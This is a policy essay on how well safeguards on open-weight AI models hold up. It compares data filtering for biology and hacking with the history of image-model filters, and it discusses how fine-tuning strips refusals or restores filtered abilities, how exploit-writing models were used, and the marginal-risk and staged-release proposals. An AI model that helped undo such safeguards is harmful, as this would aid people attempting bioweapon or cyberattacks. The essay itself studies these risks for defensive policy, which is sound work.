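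People could still undo a biology filter while pursuing other aims. The makers of Waifu Diffusion wanted better anime, and a drug company that retrained a filtered model on biology papers might unintentionally restore some of the missing knowledge. The risk is greater if the filter also removed a lot of harmless biology, because more people would have a legitimate reason to put it back.

Suitable training data is also harder to find. Image hobbyists had hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures and could see at a glance whether a new version of their model worked. Expert text on weapons is scarce, and checking a laboratory method requires a laboratory. Hacking results, like images, are easier to check. A computer can check whether an attack on a test program worked, so a model can learn by practising. Someone who wanted to restore a model's hacking ability might therefore need less expert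 text but more computing power.

The largest language models are too big to run at home. Many image generators run on an iPhone or a MacBook (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, 2024). The main network of Stable Diffusion 1 has 860 million parameters and takes up about 1.7 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The language model K3.1 Pro has nearly three trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up about 1.5 terabytes, the memory of roughly 60 high-end gaming graphics cards.

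Most people who use a model that size will have to rent servers or pay a company that runs the model for them. Kapoor and colleagues point out that such companies know which models they are running, so developers could work with them to detect misuse. Nobody could detect misuse this way when Stable Diffusion ran on a home computer. This advantage is temporary, because smaller models keep improving, and it matters less against a government or a well-funded group.

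### Differences that work against them

Filtering training data limits what a model learns, but users can supply the missing information themselves, for example by giving a photograph to an image-to-video model or scientific papers to a language model.

Casper and colleagues suggest that a model that knows nothing about a field may also be bad at finding information about it, because human experts are better than laypeople at finding answers in their field on the web. They know of no direct test on large models. Even if they are right, this handicap may shrink as models get better at research in general.

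Some dangerous abilities, such as hacking, are ordinary abilities put to bad use. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a repost of a WIRED article, reports that Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 alongside a service for finding flaws in code. A filter that allows this kind of work also leaves an attacker much of what they need. Image models have a milder version of the problem, because ordinary pictures of people teach them part of what they need to draw nudes.

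The most important difference is how much harm a single success can do. Sexual deepfakes harm people one victim at a time, so a measure that prevents half of them prevents roughly half of the harm. A single biological attack could kill a great many people, so a filter that stopped half of the would-be attackers would still leave a serious danger. That filter is no easier to undo than a filter on sexual images, but it has to meet a much higher standard. Hacking falls in between, because most attacks do limited damage but a few could shut down a hospital or a power grid.

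### Is it pointless to safeguard one model?

A developer might argue that safeguards on its own model achieve nothing while similar models without them are available. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, and the fate of Stable Diffusion 2 seems to support it. The argument also applies between countries. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, sees the popularity of Chinese open-weight models as a sign that individual developers' safeguards can do little. On this view, Moonshot's filter looks futile because DeepSeek's open-weight model scored higher on the same hacking tasks.

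Kamachee and colleagues reply that making something less convenient reduces its use even if determined people can still get it. Their main evidence is from digital piracy, including findings that legal sales rose by 11 to 14% when search engines removed links to pirated material, and that users shifted towards legal sources when search engines ranked piracy sites lower. They think friction may work particularly well against NCII because many of those who make it are teenagers with little technical skill.

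The piracy evidence supports moderation by hosting sites more directly than it supports filtering training data. The search engines made pirated files harder to find without changing the files, much as Civitai's ban made models of real people harder to find. The 11 to 14% figure measures sales, so it leaves out anyone who stopped pirating and bought nothing. Someone who can't find a pirated film can also buy a legal copy, but NCII has no legal equivalent. A frustrated user might give up, which would be a better result than in the piracy case, or might turn to a tool such as Grok.

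They also reply that timing matters, because the first widely available tools shape what users expect and attract communities that build on them, so early decisions have lasting effects. Version 1 of Stable Diffusion benefited from its early start, so a strict filter on it might have done much more good than the same filter on its successor.

The futility argument also weakens as models improve. An old model without safeguards is a good substitute only while its quality is close to that of newer models, as the many add-ons for FLUX.1 suggest. Once a model is clearly better than the unrestricted alternatives, its safeguards put people who want to misuse it at a real disadvantage.

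If every developer accepts the futility argument, none will add safeguards, and there will always be an unrestricted alternative. Kamachee and colleagues therefore call the argument a pretext for a race to the bottom. Moonshot's filter did little by itself in October 2026, but it would have mattered more if DeepSeek had adopted one too.

### One determined user

Friction works best when many people would each do a limited amount of harm. It helps less when the main worry is one capable person. Suppose that, with an unfiltered model, 100 casual users each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster and one expert has a 20% chance. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

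1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ × 0.8 ≈ 27.6%

A filter that stops all 100 casual users but not the expert lowers the risk from 27.6% to 20%. That is a reduction of only about a quarter, even though the filter stops 99% of the potential attackers. If the expert then posts a retrained model where the casual users can find it, the risk returns to 27.6%.

To do much better, the filter has to lower the expert's own chance of success. The fine-tuning that Creţu and colleagues tested took well under an hour, a delay that a serious attacker would barely notice. Months of searching for reliable text would be more of an obstacle, because the attacker might make mistakes, attract attention by asking for help, or run out of money in that time. So the scarcity of expert text matters more than the price of computing against such an attacker, although nobody has measured how long the search would take.

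Precautions outside the model may be more effective against biological weapons than against deepfakes. Making a biological weapon takes materials and laboratory skill as well as information, and suppliers can refuse suspicious orders whatever model the customer used. There is no comparable step between having an image model and making a deepfake. A filter on biology can therefore be useful even if it is only one of several obstacles.

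### Marginal risk and the case for openness

Kapoor and colleagues judge open-weight models by their "marginal risk", the extra harm they make possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, web searches and other tools. Their method has six steps:

1. Identify the threat and who might carry it out.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
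4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new defences could reduce it.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applied its risk framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. A common gap was the comparison with existing tools. For example, a language model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but this adds little risk if the same information is easy to find online.

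In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk as considerable for NCII and low for automated searches for software flaws. Photoshop users had been making fake nudes for years, but fine-tuned image models let people with no skill depict a particular person. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to stop general-purpose image models from spreading, but that acting against models tailored for NCII was both feasible and justified. Civitai's ban a year later went further.

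Their low rating for software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. GLM-5.3 is a test of both assumptions. Vonk reports that it built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts in one of Anthropic's tests. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release publicly, did so 56 times. According to Fasano and colleagues, selected defenders had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They had a useful head start, but GLM-5.3's weights were public within about five months.

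Openness also has large benefits. Kapoor and colleagues argue that it gives more people a say in what a model should do, increases competition, and lets hospitals and banks use models without sending private data to another company. Researchers can repeat an experiment years later, which is often impossible with closed models because their owners retire them. Most of the experiments on concept erasure and refusals depended on public weights, so without openness we would know much less about how these safeguards fail. *Media Monitor* cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power.

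Lambert (2026) defends openness against more recent evidence in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. Within weeks, developers disclosed so many critical software vulnerabilities that people called the month "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert still largely held his view, but he was nervous and no longer sure "fine" was the right word for such an expensive period of repairs.

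Lambert argues that an exploit is only one part of an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to make a web page that could copy files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit. This is reasonable, although criminals are already good at luring people to web pages. He also thinks open models help defenders keep up with attackers. The October disclosures are consistent with that, since defenders disclose flaws to fix them, but until people install the fix, attackers can also use each disclosure to find the flaw.

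Marginal risk is a limited basis for deciding whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits or account for dangers nobody has thought of. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison made at release can't determine how much harm will follow, because later fine-tuning may weaken the model's safeguards. It recommends deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation.

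Small increases in risk can also add up. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5% over the one before, every developer can say its own model adds little, but together they raise the risk by 63%. Black Forest Labs tested rival models to estimate the marginal risk of FLUX.2, and a new model looks safer in that kind of comparison when its rivals are worse.

### Proposals for managing open-weight models

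Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in five areas: training data, tamper-resistant training, tests of tampering, staged release, and tracing models after release. The history of image models gives some idea of which are most promising.

Data filtering has the best support, but its results are uneven. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can produce durable safeguards when developers remove whole fields of science or engineering from the training data. It works less well for simpler tendencies such as toxicity, and OpenAI's researchers found it ineffective for gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so, as with Wan, outsiders can't tell whether a filter failed because it was too weak or because filtering was the wrong approach.

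Tamper-resistant training has a weaker record. Casper and colleagues find that the best methods withstand only several hundred steps of harmful fine-tuning when other teams attack them. Casper and colleagues suggest applying these methods for longer or during pretraining, which nobody seems to have tried on a large scale.

Tampering tests would be relatively cheap and would show buyers, hosts and regulators how well a safeguard holds up. Yet Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with fine-tuning attacks before release. They warn that without such tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that look good on ordinary evaluations.

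In a staged release, a developer gives some people limited access before publishing the weights. Zhipu offered GLM-5.3 to trusted partners for about two weeks first. This can give defenders time to fix software, and it is the last chance to hold back a dangerous model. But it does little good if nobody tries to undo the safeguards during that time, or if the developer will publish the weights regardless. The first Stable Diffusion also had a staged release, but the only thing added as a result was its safety checker.

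A developer can also keep part of the model on its own servers while users run the rest. This preserves some control until it publishes the whole model, but sending data back and forth slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part if it is small.

Methods for tracing models could reveal which base model someone used, even if the uploader doesn't name it. Some of these methods use only patterns in the weights. Tracing would make counts of derived models more reliable and help hosts find modified copies under new names, but it wouldn't stop anyone from misusing a model.

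Casper and colleagues deliberately leave out nontechnical measures, including hosts' rules and usage policies. For image models, such measures probably inconvenienced users as much as most technical safeguards did. They may be less effective against language models that don't refuse requests, because those models have many lawful uses and Hugging Face openly hosts thousands of them.

### A biology filter and a hacking filter

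Imagine two large open-weight language models of similar quality. The developer of one removed hazardous biology from all of its training data, and the developer of the other removed hacking material just as thoroughly. Both then trained their models to refuse harmful requests.

GLIDE was trained on almost no images of people, while the models of Creţu and colleagues were trained on few images of children but plenty of adults. A language model trained without specialised facts about pathogens is more like GLIDE, because those facts are hard to work out from general knowledge. One trained without material on hacking is more like the models of Creţu and colleagues, because its training data still covers programming, networks and operating systems, and many attacks combine knowledge of these.

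| Prediction | Biology filter | Hacking filter |
|---|---|---|
| Users remove the refusals within two weeks | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| The model lacks most of the dangerous ability at release | Likely, unless the user supplies documents | Unlikely |
| A skilled team can restore most of what is missing in a few days | Unlikely | Likely |
| Someone openly publishes a restored version within a year | Unlikely | Likely, unless a better unfiltered model is available |

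The predictions about refusals deserve the most confidence, because the evidence from image and language models agrees and covers many releases. The predictions about hacking deserve moderate confidence. They are based largely on K3.1 Pro, and a model with no hacking material at any stage of its training might be considerably worse at hacking.

We should be less confident in the biology predictions than the *Deep Ignorance* results alone might suggest, because those models were small. The image record also suggests faster restoration, since volunteers taught GLIDE to draw people in less than two months. The main reasons to expect a biology filter to last longer are that few people want to undo it and that the necessary text is scarce. Neither would stop a company from restoring much of the missing biology for legitimate research.

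The biology prediction would be wrong if a skilled team, using only published papers, could bring a large filtered model up to the level of an unfiltered one in a few days. The hacking prediction would be wrong if a model filtered from the start of pretraining was among the best at writing software but could barely attack it, even after a few days of fine-tuning.
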